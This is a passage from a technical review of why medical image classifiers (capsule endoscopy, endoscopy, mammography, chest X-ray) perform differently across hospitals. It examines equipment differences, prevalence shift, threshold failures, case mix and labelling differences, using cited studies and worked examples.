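Smedsrud and colleagues, who introduced Kvasir-Capsule, recorded it with the Olympus Endocapsule 10 system, using the EC-S10 capsule and RE-10 recorder. Other recent papers also list this system, but Yang and colleagues incorrectly list the capsule as the PillCam SB2 or SB3. The frames measure 336 by 336 pixels, the same size as the Olympus frames in Galar. The dataset's own paper is the record to rely on for the device, because the Norwegian team removed all metadata from the files and gave them random names to protect patients.

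The mistake matters because Yang and colleagues built a benchmark on it, pairing Kvasir-Capsule with Galar to measure whether a training change carries over to another manufacturer's capsules. But Galar includes recordings from the Olympus Endocapsule 10, the system that produced Kvasir-Capsule. Anyone relying on the wrong label would treat Galar's Olympus videos as unfamiliar and its PillCam videos as familiar, when the opposite is true. They would then mistake a good score on the Olympus videos for evidence that the change carries over to another manufacturer's capsules.

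Acquisition shift could plausibly have weakened the training change that the paper tested. The change gives the network two maps calculated from each frame, alongside the image. One estimates where there is blood from the pixels' colours, and the other models how the capsule's light fades. Across six training runs, this raised an EfficientNet-B0 network's mean AUC on Kvasir-Capsule from 0.760 to 0.783, but on frames from ten Galar videos, the same networks only went from 0.636 to 0.638. The paper's abstract says that about 60% of the gain carries over, but that figure is for ConvNeXt-Tiny, which gained 0.018 on Kvasir-Capsule and 0.011 on Galar. A third network, ResNet-18, got worse on both.

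The blood map is unlikely to have done much direct harm on Galar, even though its formula may not suit another capsule's colours. When Yang and colleagues blanked out both maps at test time on Kvasir-Capsule, the AUC fell by only 0.002, so the trained network barely used them. The AUCs on Galar also varied by about 0.03 to 0.04 between training runs, more than any of the gains.

The equipment in the opening capsule example is only partly known. Nearly all the CV2024 training frames come from two capsule systems, Kvasir-Capsule's Endocapsule 10 and the PillCam SB3 that filmed SEE-AI. Galar, the external test set, includes recordings from both, so some of its images came from capsule systems the networks had trained on. Hanson and Jha note that the competition's organisers did not report which devices produced the Delhi images. The organisers had shrunk all the CV2024 frames, including the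 Delhi test frames, to 224 by 224 pixels, so the Delhi frames shared a processing step with the training images that the Galar frames did not.

Acquisition shift fits the colour experiment better than it fits the flips and rotations, which leave colours unchanged. The colour change that lowered CAFormer's score in Delhi and raised it on Galar multiplied each colour channel by a random factor and added a random offset, which is roughly what a different lamp or sensor does. Training on such images should help most where colours vary, as they may in Galar, whose recordings come from four capsule systems. But the differences between single training runs were only about 0.02, so the colour result is only suggestive.

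### The same images under 16 settings

Patients differ between hospitals as well as cameras, so comparing hospitals doesn't isolate the effect of the camera. Jong, Kusters and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems on performance*, avoided this problem by testing classifiers on one set of images processed in different ways. Olympus endoscopy processors can increase contrast and sharpness with two types of enhancement, A and B, each at eight strengths. A hospital's technical staff usually choose the setting in advance, and many endoscopists may not know which one they are using.

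The team trained two classifiers. One detected early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet, and was trained on 6,223 images, nearly all at setting A5. The other separated potentially cancerous bowel polyps from harmless ones and was trained on 3,288 images at A3 and A5. The team then used software that replicates the processor's settings to convert each test set into 16 versions. Patients, labels and prevalence were the same in all 16, so only the image processing could change the results.

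| | Sensitivity, original test | Range over 16 settings | Specificity, original test | Range over 16 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's, ordinary training | 90% | 83–92% | 89% | 84–91% |
| Barrett's, trained on all settings | 90% | 89–91% | 90% | 90–91% |
| Polyps, ordinary training | 79% | 78–85% | 63% | 45–63% |
| Polyps, trained on all settings | 78% | 78–80% | 63% | 55–63% |

The random changes in contrast, colour and sharpness used in ordinary training did not keep the results stable. Training on images converted to all 16 settings made them much more stable, although the narrower range for the polyp classifier's specificity could be due to chance. More extreme training data made the results less stable, with sensitivities from 66% to 89% for a Barrett's classifier trained only on setting A8.

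The table also shows that the new training helped at some settings and hurt at others. The Barrett's classifier's sensitivity rose from 83%, its lowest with ordinary training, to at least 89% at one setting, but fell from 92% to at most 91% at another. For polyps, the best sensitivity fell from 85% to no more than 80%. Depending on the setting, a developer who tested only one could have concluded that the new training helped, hurt or made no difference. The original test sets showed almost no difference.

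Much of this variation probably comes from scores shifting relative to a fixed threshold, as in the example of the warmer light. A later paper from the same group, Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia*, also reports the AUC. The researchers tested an older Barrett's classifier on 396 images in all 16 versions. For the middle half of the settings, sensitivity ranged from 81% to 94% and specificity from 68% to 78%, but the AUC ranged only from 0.88 to 0.91. The settings hardly affected how well the classifier ranked the images, but they changed which images crossed the threshold.

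A newer version of the classifier varied less across the settings, with sensitivities between 89% and 92% for the middle half of them. Its developers had added the enhancement settings to its training, but they had also changed the network, the pretraining and the training images, so the improvement can't be attributed to the settings alone. Both papers simulated the settings on images from Olympus equipment, so they don't show how large the effect is between manufacturers.

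### A newer mammography machine

Breast screening provides evidence from a much larger programme. Mammography machines differ in how they process images. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* compares makers ranging from Hologic, whose images emphasise sharp features most, to Siemens, whose images emphasise soft ones.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography classifier on 115,973 women from five British screening services. It performed about equally well on images from Hologic, Siemens and GE machines, but its results differed between two Hologic models. It recalled 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from the older Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% when they came from the newer Selenia Dimensions. The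 two models screened different women, so differences between the patients could explain some of the gap, but the manufacturer's name is evidently a poor guide to whether a classifier will behave similarly on images from two machines.

The researchers then ran the classifier at 12 London screening sites without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set its threshold on images from 2016, and the live run took place in 2023. In the first weeks, it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team raised the threshold, the classifier's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the live run and the earlier test on stored images, so the classifier still ranked women as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores.

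Kelly and colleagues describe this as a shift between the 2016 and 2023 data and do not attribute it to the machines alone. The human readers' results also changed, and the mix of women varied from week to week. The live run therefore shows that a shift can make a threshold unsuitable without worsening the ranking. The comparison of the two Hologic models is better evidence that equipment can cause a shift.

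### Separating the machine from the hospital

To separate the two causes, researchers need the same machine in two hospitals and different machines in one. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, found this arrangement in northern Spain. Hospitals in Santander and Torrelavega used the same Fujifilm X-ray model, and Torrelavega also had machines from Carestream and General Electric (GE).

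One study trained the VGG16 network to recognise COVID-19 on 300 Fujifilm images from Santander, half showing COVID-19 and half showing healthy lungs. All the images came from one machine model, so the network could not use differences between hospitals or machines to tell the two groups apart. The study then compared the network's AUC on four test sets of 94 images each, also half COVID-19.

| Comparison | Difference the researchers attribute it to | AUC lost |
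|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm in Santander to Fujifilm in Torrelavega | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Fujifilm to Carestream, both in Torrelavega | Image processing | 0.091 |
| Carestream to GE, both in Torrelavega | Response function | 0.146 |

The response function is the rule that turns the X-ray dose reaching the detector into a pixel value. It is linear on the GE machine, so doubling the dose doubles the value, and logarithmic on the other two, where doubling the dose adds a fixed amount. Doses of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units become 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a linear scale but 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic scale therefore gives lightly exposed areas more contrast, relative to heavily exposed ones, than the linear scale does. The network did no better than guessing on the GE images.

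The change of machine accounted for 0.237 of the total loss of 0.335, and the change of hospital accounted for the rest. This supports the equipment explanation, because there was no link between machine and disease for the network to learn, but equipment was not the whole cause. The cause of the loss at each step is less certain. The GE machine also has its own image processing, so the last step combines two differences. Each test set contained different patients, and two hospitals with the same Fujifilm model may configure it differently. The study used only one type of network.

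When the researchers grouped the test images by the network's internal features, the groups matched the three makes of machine and did not separate COVID-19 from healthy lungs. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals mixed together. The grouping stayed the same after they cropped out the metal markers, so it did not depend on markers like those that identified the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

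They also replaced about a third of the 300 training images with GE ones, which lowered the AUC on the Santander Fujifilm images by 0.080. Mixing in Fujifilm images from the other hospital instead lowered it by only 0.029, which could be chance. A developer with only the internal test would have rejected the GE images. Those images may have improved the results on GE machines, but the team tested only the network trained entirely on Santander's Fujifilm images on the other machines. The researchers suggest training a separate classifier for each machine model, which would avoid this conflict but leave each new machine model without a classifier until someone collected images from it.

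### Making the images look alike

If appearance were the whole cause, making new images look like the training images would restore the classifier's accuracy without any retraining. Imtiaz and Iakovidis tried this with networks that detect polyps. Their method uses the Lab colour system, which describes each pixel by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. They calculate the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each channel over the whole training dataset, then adjust every new image to match:

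new value = (training spread ÷ image spread) × (old value − image average) + training average

If the training images have an average lightness of 55 and a spread of 15, and a new image has an average of 40 and a spread of 10, normalisation changes a pixel of lightness 50 in the new image to 1.5 × (50 − 40) + 55 = 70. Developers of glaucoma classifiers normalise the colours of eye photographs for the same reason.

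For ordinary colonoscopy, the researchers trained the networks on a dataset filmed with Olympus equipment and tested them on two datasets from mixed sources, EDD2020 and KUMC. For capsule endoscopy, they trained the networks on Kvasir-Capsule and tested them on images from KID, a dataset filmed with a third make of capsule, the MiroCam. The networks' weights were the same for both columns of scores.

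| Test images | Network | AUC, original images | AUC, adjusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDD2020 | YOLOv7 | 0.773 | 0.792 |
| KUMC | ResNet50 | 0.653 | 0.703 |
| KUMC | InceptionV3 | 0.714 | 0.933 |
| KID | YOLOv7 | 0.756 | 0.851 |
| KID | InceptionV3 | 0.792 | 0.851 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 30.7%" is the relative rise in AUC from 0.714 to 0.933, by far the largest gain in the table. On the same KUMC images, ResNet50 gained only 0.050, reaching 0.703, so how much colour mattered depended heavily on the network. Because the AUC rose, the original colours must have disturbed the ranking of the images, as they would in a dataset that mixes several cameras.

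The test sets are small, with 79 to 180 images each. KID's has 44 polyp images and 35 normal ones, so moving a single polyp image from below all the normal images to above them in the classifier's ranking would add 0.023 to the AUC. Three such moves would more than account for InceptionV3's gain there. One of the paper's other figures must also be wrong. On the adjusted EDD2020 images, the paper gives InceptionV3 a sensitivity of 96.0%, a specificity of 95.2% and an AUC of 0.861, but that sensitivity and specificity would require an AUC of at least 0.91. The F1 score implies a specificity nearer 55%.

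Imtiaz and Iakovidis conclude that low-level appearance causes a substantial part of the drop between datasets. Their results support the claim that colour contributes to the drop. But they do not report the networks' scores on held-out images from the training datasets, so readers can't tell how much colour contributes or whether 0.851 on KID is a full or partial recovery.

The method may also work less well for other findings. Doctors recognise polyps largely by shape, which a colour adjustment preserves, but they recognise bleeding and erythema by colour. The formula gives every image the same average redness, so it would shift a frame filled with fresh blood towards the colour of an ordinary one and remove part of the sign that the classifier needs.

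## Third explanation: the share of diseased images differs

Suppose a developer has two classifiers for the same disease. Model A correctly classifies 80% of diseased images and 90% of healthy ones. Model B, which differs from A by one training change, correctly classifies 90% of diseased images and 80% of healthy ones. On a test set where half the images show the disease, B has the higher F1 score, 0.857 against 0.842. On a test set where a tenth show it, A has the higher score, 0.593 against 0.486.

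Prevalence shift, a difference in the share of diseased images, can alone reverse the comparison between two networks, even when the cameras, the kinds of patient and the labelling are identical in both test sets. Neither network need have learned anything wrong. A hospital shortcut also depends on prevalence, but in that case the difference causes the problem during training, by rewarding the network for recognising the hospital.

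### Accuracy, precision and F1 at any prevalence

Let *s* be the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the prevalence. Of all the images in a large test set, a share *sp* are diseased images that the classifier flags, and a share (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) are healthy images that it flags by mistake. It follows that

accuracy = *sp* + *c*(1 − *p*)

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

F1 = 2*sp* / (*sp* + *p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

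*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives an equivalent formula for F1 from sensitivity and precision. The formulas for all three measures contain *p*. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, does not depend on *p* and is 0.85 for both models at every prevalence.

| Prevalence | Accuracy, A / B | Precision, A / B | F1, A / B |
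|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.970 / 0.947 | 0.877 / 0.923 |
| 50% | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.889 / 0.818 | 0.842 / 0.857 |
| 10% | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.471 / 0.333 | 0.593 / 0.486 |
| 1% | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.075 / 0.043 | 0.137 / 0.083 |

The order changes because prevalence affects how many more diseased images B finds than A and how many more false alarms it raises. Among 1,000 images at 50% prevalence, B finds 50 more diseased images and raises 50 more false alarms. At 10% prevalence, it finds only 10 more diseased images and raises 90 more false alarms.

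The two models have equal F1 scores at a prevalence of about 41% and equal accuracy at 50%. Between those prevalences, B has the better F1 and A the better accuracy, so two developers could disagree about which model did better on the same test set. A has the higher precision at any prevalence, because B raises twice as many false alarms and finds only an eighth more disease.

A and B could be the same network with different thresholds. Suppose the scores of healthy images follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of diseased images follow the same curve centred on 2.12. A threshold of 1.28 then gives A's sensitivity and specificity, and a threshold of 0.84 gives B's. The AUC is 0.93 in both cases. At a fixed threshold, a training change that only raised every score by 0.44 would turn A into B. F1 would improve on one test set and worsen on another,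 while the AUC stayed the same.

A developer who knows the prevalence at the hospital where the classifier will be used can use these formulas to predict its precision there. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends this for rare diseases. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a test set with the true mix needs about 10,000 labelled healthy cases for every diseased one, which is often impractical. Developers can instead measure sensitivity and specificity on a smaller test set with a larger share of diseased cases, then combine them with the true prevalence to calculate precision.

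### One set of images, two prevalences

A competition on Barrett's oesophagus is a real case in which almost nothing but the prevalence changed. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teams built classifiers to find neoplasia, early cancerous change, in endoscopy images. The public training set had 158 images with neoplasia and 2,937 without. The hidden test set had 3,232 with and 23,176 without, a prevalence of 12%.

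That is far more disease than doctors see in routine checks of Barrett's patients, so the organisers also scored every classifier on 1,000 resampled test sets. Each set contained all 23,176 images without neoplasia, plus one randomly chosen image with neoplasia for every hundred without.

Teams were ranked by precision at 90% sensitivity. The winner, IMSY, from the German Cancer Research Center, had a precision of 0.320 on the full test set and 0.035 on the resampled ones. The difference in prevalence accounts for the whole drop. A precision of 0.320 at 12% prevalence means the classifier flagged about 27% of healthy images. With one diseased image per hundred healthy ones, the same false positive rate gives a precision of 0.033, or about 29 false alarms for each diseased image correctly flagged.

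With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the classifier with fewer false alarms has the higher precision at any prevalence, so a change in prevalence can't reorder the teams on this measure except through sampling noise. IMSY came first at both prevalences.

The order did change on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which roughly averages precision over all levels of sensitivity. IMSY led on the full test set with 0.822, but a team from the University of Tokyo had the highest median on the resampled sets, 0.532. The Tokyo team led narrowly, coming first in 58% of the resampled sets, while another team, MEDAI, came first in 40% and IMSY in almost none.

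The lower prevalence makes AUPRC depend far more on the highest-scoring healthy images. A classifier that finds half the neoplasia while flagging 1% of healthy images has a precision of 0.87 at the full test set's prevalence and 0.33 at one in a hundred. A few healthy images with very high scores therefore have little effect on AUPRC in the first test but lower it a great deal in the second. IMSY's classifier was better overall but probably worse among the highest scores.

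The competing systems differed in many ways, so the competition doesn't isolate the effect of one training change. It does show that a team choosing between two finished classifiers by AUPRC could have picked either one, depending only on the share of diseased images the organisers put in the test set.

### Training changes that favour the rare class

Several common training changes alter how often a classifier predicts a rare class. Developers use them because a network trained on mostly healthy images can reach a low loss while rarely predicting disease. The classifier from SAINTS, one of the competing teams, was 97.25% accurate on 619 images held out from the training set, and it detected 21 of the 32 images with neoplasia. Labeling every image healthy would have been 94.8% accurate.

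Class-balanced sampling shows the network images of rare classes more often than they occur. Class weights instead multiply the loss on each rare-class image. In theory, both have the same effect on the scores. Cross-entropy training fits the network's probabilities to the mix of classes in the loss, so if diseased images count *w* times as much as they should, the network learns odds of disease that are *w* times too high. For example, an image with a 10% chance of showing disease has odds of 1 to 9. If each diseased image counts nine times, the odds become 9 to 9 and the network gives the image a score of 0.50.

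Borderline images then cross the threshold, so sensitivity to the rare class rises and specificity falls, much as they did between model A and model B. The change improves results on a test set with many diseased images and worsens them on one with few.

Focal loss instead multiplies the cross-entropy for each image by (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. (Developers can vary the exponent, but 2 is a common choice.) An image with a *q* of 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss, while an image with a *q* of 0.5 keeps 25%. The difficult images then have the most influence on the weights, and the easy ones, most of them healthy, have almost none.

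Focal loss also pulls scores towards the middle. A network that minimised it perfectly would give an image with a 10% chance of disease a score of about 0.31, and one with a 90% chance a score of about 0.69. An image with a 50% chance would still score 0.50, so focal loss alone wouldn't change which of two classes scored higher. Developers often combine it with class weights, which would change which class scored higher for some images.

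Under this explanation, rebalancing the training set shifts the scores without changing how the images rank. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) makes the general point that the class mix in training should not change a probabilistic classifier's trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms on test data. That holds for a network that has learned the right probabilities, but real networks learn from a few hundred rare images, and rebalancing can change which features they learn.

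For example, Hanson and Jha trained the CAFormer network on the capsule images once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with a class-weighted focal loss. The focal loss raised mean AUC from 0.668 to 0.734 in Delhi and from 0.690 to 0.717 on Galar, so it improved the ranking of the images as well as shifting their scores. Macro F1 rose by 0.029 in Delhi and 0.007 on Galar. MCC rose from 0.055 to 0.105 in Delhi but fell from 0.253 to 0.245 on Galar. Each version was trained only once, so the Galar differences are too small to be strong evidence.

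### Correcting the scores for a new prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, a developer can correct a classifier without retraining it. The developer multiplies the predicted probability of each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a network trained at 50% prevalence gives an image a 0.50 probability of disease, and prevalence at the new hospital is 10%. The disease probability becomes 0.50 × (0.10 ÷ 0.50) = 0.10, and the healthy probability becomes 0.50 × (0.90 ÷ 0.50) = 0.90. These already add up to one, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.10. An image that scored 0.90 drops to 0.50. With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the images, so the AUC stays the same and only the decisions change.

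The correction works because a probability of disease depends on how common the disease is, as well as on how typical the image is of diseased and of healthy patients. Dividing by the old prevalence removes its effect, and multiplying by the new prevalence replaces it with the right value. After class-balanced sampling, the old prevalence is the one in the resampled data, not the one in the original dataset.

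The method assumes that diseased images look the same at the old and new hospitals, that healthy images do too, and that only the proportions of the two differ. The network's probabilities must also be calibrated, so that, for example, about a fifth of the source images with a score of 0.2 are diseased.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) varied the difference in class balance between development and deployment data across 30 medical classification tasks. When the change in prevalence was ignored, the classifiers' probabilities became miscalibrated, the threshold chosen during development was no longer the best one, and measures such as accuracy, F1 and MCC no longer reliably indicated performance in deployment. They propose estimating the new prevalence and adjusting the classifier to it, which requires no labelled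 images from the new hospital.

The 2025 journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, again uses 30 tasks and adds evidence that the new prevalence can be estimated accurately from the data.

Prevalence can be estimated without labels. Model A flags 80% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones. If it flags 17% of the images at a new hospital, the prevalence there must be 10%, because 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.17.

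The estimate can be wrong if the classifier's specificity changes. Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but a new camera makes more healthy tissue look inflamed and the specificity drops to 80%. Model A now flags 26% of images, and the formula gives a prevalence of 23%. The correction would then raise every disease score, even though the classifier was already producing too many false alarms.

### Thresholds that fail at another hospital

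Two studies of chest X-rays show large failures of thresholds between hospitals, and in both the pattern of errors points to more than prevalence.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays. For each finding, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on NIH images set aside for tuning. They then applied those thresholds to 720 Stanford Hospital X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Radiologists had labelled these 720 X-rays by consensus.

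The DenseNet-121's sensitivity for oedema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it detected one of 121 cases. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. Its AUC at Stanford was still above 0.82 for both findings. The second network, a vision transformer, detected no oedema.

Oedema was more common in the Stanford images (17%) than in the NIH test set (2%). A threshold suited to a rare finding is high, because lowering it adds many false alarms for each extra case found. At Stanford, a lower threshold would have given a better F1. But a change in prevalence alone would have left the sensitivity at 0.424, since sensitivity depends only on the diseased images. The scores of patients with oedema must also have been lower at Stanford.

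The correction for prevalence would have moved the odds of oedema in the right direction, multiplying them by about nine, but it cannot account for the fall in scores. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing the thresholds again on a local sample before use, which deals with both problems.

The vision transformer's sensitivity to atelectasis, partial collapse of a lung, rose from 0.495 to 0.700 at Stanford. Atelectasis was also more common there, at 32% compared with 10%. Higher prevalence therefore accompanied higher sensitivity for atelectasis but a sharp drop in sensitivity for another finding. A single training change could look good or bad at Stanford depending on which finding the developer examined.

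Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven networks on each of four large X-ray datasets and tested every network on all four. They too chose thresholds for the best F1 on the source dataset and kept them fixed. F1 fell further and more often than AUC when the networks moved to a new dataset. The results for one of them, a ResNet50 trained on the NIH images, were:

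| Test images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (internal) | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.755 | 0.758 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.882 | 0.982 | 0.175 | 0.321 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 0.664 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.286 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 0.538 | 0.921 | 0.275 | 0.332 |

On the Spanish images, the network ranked patients almost as well as on images from its training source, but its F1 was no better than on the Stanford images, where its ranking was close to guessing. A developer who looked only at F1 couldn't have told whether the classifier needed new thresholds or had stopped working.

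The size of the fall in F1 is less certain than its direction. At the class balance of the NIH images, a sensitivity of 0.808 and a specificity of 0.755 on each of the six labels would give a macro F1 of about 0.36, but the paper reports 0.758. Although averages over six labels can hide large differences between them, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the reported internal F1 scores are too high or the specificities too low.

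Prevalence partly explains these results. Pneumothorax made up about 5% of the NIH images and 0.2% of the Spanish ones, or roughly five cases, and it counts for a sixth of the macro F1. But prevalence can't explain why specificity drops from 0.755 to 0.175 at a fixed threshold. Healthy patients in Spain must have received higher scores than healthy patients at the NIH. Prevalence also can't explain an AUC of 0.538, because AUC does not depend on how many patients in each class a test set contains.

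Sensitivity fell sharply in Chapagai and colleagues' Stanford test, but in most of Rafferty and Rajan's external tests, specificity did. A training change that made a network more likely to report disease would therefore have helped in the Stanford test but worsened the results in those external tests.

### Class balance in the capsule images

In the opening capsule example, flips and rotations raised macro F1 in Delhi and lowered it slightly on Galar, while the AUC barely changed. A shift in how readily the network chose each class would produce this pattern, and it would affect macro F1 very differently on the two test sets.

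Handa and colleagues report that the Delhi test set has 3,526 normal frames, 334 of bleeding, 181 of ulcers, 155 of lymphangiectasia, 49 of erosions, 48 of foreign bodies, 37 of angioectasia and 17 of erythema. In Galar, normal and erythema frames both reached the cap of 500 per class, so the 14% share of normal frames there can't be used to estimate how common such frames are in German patients.

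The effect on a single class can be large. Suppose a network finds half the erythema frames and mislabels 2% of all other frames as erythema. Its F1 for erythema is 0.15 in Delhi and 0.62 on Galar, although its error rates are the same on both. If a training change makes it find 70% of the erythema frames but mislabel 4% of the others, its F1 falls to 0.12 in Delhi and rises to 0.72 on Galar. A change in the opposite direction would help in Delhi and hurt on Galar, as the flips and rotations did.

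Flips and rotations could plausibly have had that effect because random distortion makes repeated frames harder to memorise. Both versions of the network trained with class-balanced sampling, which repeats rare frames many times. The training data contain 28,663 normal frames but only 663 ulcer frames, so each ulcer frame appeared about 43 times as often as each normal one. Without flips and rotations, every repeat was identical, and the network could lower its loss by memorising those frames instead of learning what ulcers look like. The version trained with flips and rotations may therefore have been less likely to label normal frames as diseased.

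Class-balanced sampling also trains a network as if every class were equally common. This is nearly true of the Galar test set, but in the Delhi test set normal frames outnumber erythema frames by 207 to 1. If the network gives a Delhi frame a probability of 0.90 for erythema and 0.10 for normal, correcting for prevalence lowers the probability of erythema to 0.04.

Other results from Hanson and Jha don't fit this explanation well. They trained four CAFormer networks with ordinary sampling and cross-entropy, so 76% of the training frames were normal, close to the 81% in Delhi. If a mismatch in class balance were the main problem, these networks should have done well in Delhi and poorly on Galar. Instead, their MCC was between −0.018 and 0.055 in Delhi, no better than chance or barely better, and between 0.233 and 0.261 on Galar. A CAFormer trained at the same image size with class-balanced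 sampling, flips and rotations did better in Delhi (0.148) and worse on Galar (0.220). Its training schedule also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, but something other than class balance must have been wrong with the Delhi predictions.

A nearly constant AUC is weak evidence for prevalence shift, because a different camera or a shortcut could also leave the order of the scores almost unchanged.

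Hanson and Jha's existing networks could be used to test the role of class balance without new training. One check is to count how often each version classified an image as normal on each test set. Another is to redraw the Galar frames in Delhi's proportions and score both versions again. If flips and rotations then helped on Galar too, the original reversal came from the cap of 500. If they still made no difference or lowered the score, the cause was the images, the labels, or chance variation in a single run.

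## Fourth explanation: patients and labels differ

The correction for prevalence works only if two hospitals differ in nothing but their share of diseased patients. Clinical epidemiologists, who study how well medical tests work in different groups of people, have long warned that patients with the same diagnosis differ from one setting to another. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that the labels also differ, and that this shift, rather than one in the images, explains why chest X-ray classifiers transfer poorly.

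If they are right, detecting "pneumonia" can be a different task in one dataset than in another. A training change can then make a classifier better at one task and worse at the other, even when the cameras and the prevalence are the same.

### Advanced disease and borderline cases

Case mix is the range of patients in a dataset, including how advanced the disease is in those who have it and how closely those without it resemble them. Most diseases vary in degree, and tests make most of their mistakes on patients near the line between having the disease and not having it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either clearly pregnant or a friend or relative who is not, so the test looks more accurate than it would among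 women in the first days of pregnancy.

They also describe an invented example in which a family doctor is choosing a test for bacterial throat and nose infections. The test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers first tried it on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity was 72% and its specificity 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, the precision formula gives 78% with the clinic's figures and 50% with the general population's. The formula is accurate only if the sensitivity and specificity put into it apply to the doctor's patients, and these often change along with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed such a link.

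Case mix can also reverse a comparison between two versions of a classifier. Suppose a training change makes a network better at finding subtle ulcers and slightly worse at finding advanced ones, while specificity stays the same. Its sensitivity then depends on which ulcers are in the test set:

| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced ulcers | 98% | 96% |
| Subtle ulcers | 40% | 60% |
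| Test set with 5% subtle ulcers | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Test set with 50% subtle ulcers | 69% | 78% |

The change helps wherever subtle ulcers make up more than about 9% of all ulcers. A developer whose test set contains only textbook cases would reject it.

Switching to the AUC does not solve this problem, although it did for prevalence. The AUC for all ulcers is the average of the AUCs for advanced and subtle ulcers, weighted by each type's share of the ulcers. If the AUC is 0.99 for advanced ulcers and 0.75 for subtle ones, the overall AUC is 0.978 on a test set where 5% of the ulcers are subtle and 0.87 on one where 50% are.

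To isolate the effect of case mix, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, fitted a model to one group of simulated patients and tested it on another group whose characteristics varied less. The link between characteristics and outcome was the same in both groups, so the model was equally correct for both, but its median AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. In a second simulation, the new patients' characteristics varied more and the link was weaker. The AUC stayed at 0.92, which hid the model's error, because a correct model would have reached 0.96 on those patients.

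Researchers can separate the two causes by calculating the AUC a model would have on the new patients if its probabilities were exactly right. They simulate an outcome for each patient using the model's own probability, then score the model against those outcomes. This method was applied to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury using only age and two clinical signs. The model's AUC was 0.71 in the study that produced it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 others. In one of the 14, the AUC was 0.68 and the expected value was 0.69, so differences in the patients explain most of the fall from 0.71. With an image classifier, overconfident probabilities would make the expected AUC too high.

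### Labels with the same name

Annotation shift is a difference between datasets in how people or programs assigned the labels. Most labels in the large chest X-ray collections come from programs that search radiologists' reports for the names of findings. Such a program needs a rule for findings that the radiologist mentions only as possible. Zech and colleagues' program counted a possible pneumonia at Mount Sinai as pneumonia. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, counted uncertain findings in the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections as absent. An X-ray reported as "possible pneumonia" would be a positive example under the first rule and a negative one under the second.

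In other datasets, one reader or a panel labels the images by looking at them. A single reader's labels reflect that reader's habits, and using a panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes. But readers who see only the image may not know the patient's symptoms and blood results, which the radiologist who wrote the report knew.

Random labelling errors lower the measured AUC. Let *e* be the share of images labelled diseased that are really healthy, and *f* the share labelled healthy that are really diseased. If the errors have nothing to do with how the images look within each true class, then

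measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − *e* − *f*) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If the true AUC is 0.90, *e* is 15% and *f* is 2%, the measured AUC is 0.83. Such errors shrink the difference between two versions of a classifier but do not reverse it.

If two hospitals consistently define a label differently, a change that improves a classifier at one can make it worse at the other. Suppose one hospital calls any break in the bowel lining wider than 3 mm an ulcer, and another uses 5 mm. Of 100 lesions, 20 are between the two limits. A network that labels half of those 20 as ulcers and gets the other 80 right scores 90% at both hospitals. If a training change makes it follow the first hospital's rule perfectly, it scores 100% there and 80% at the second hospital.

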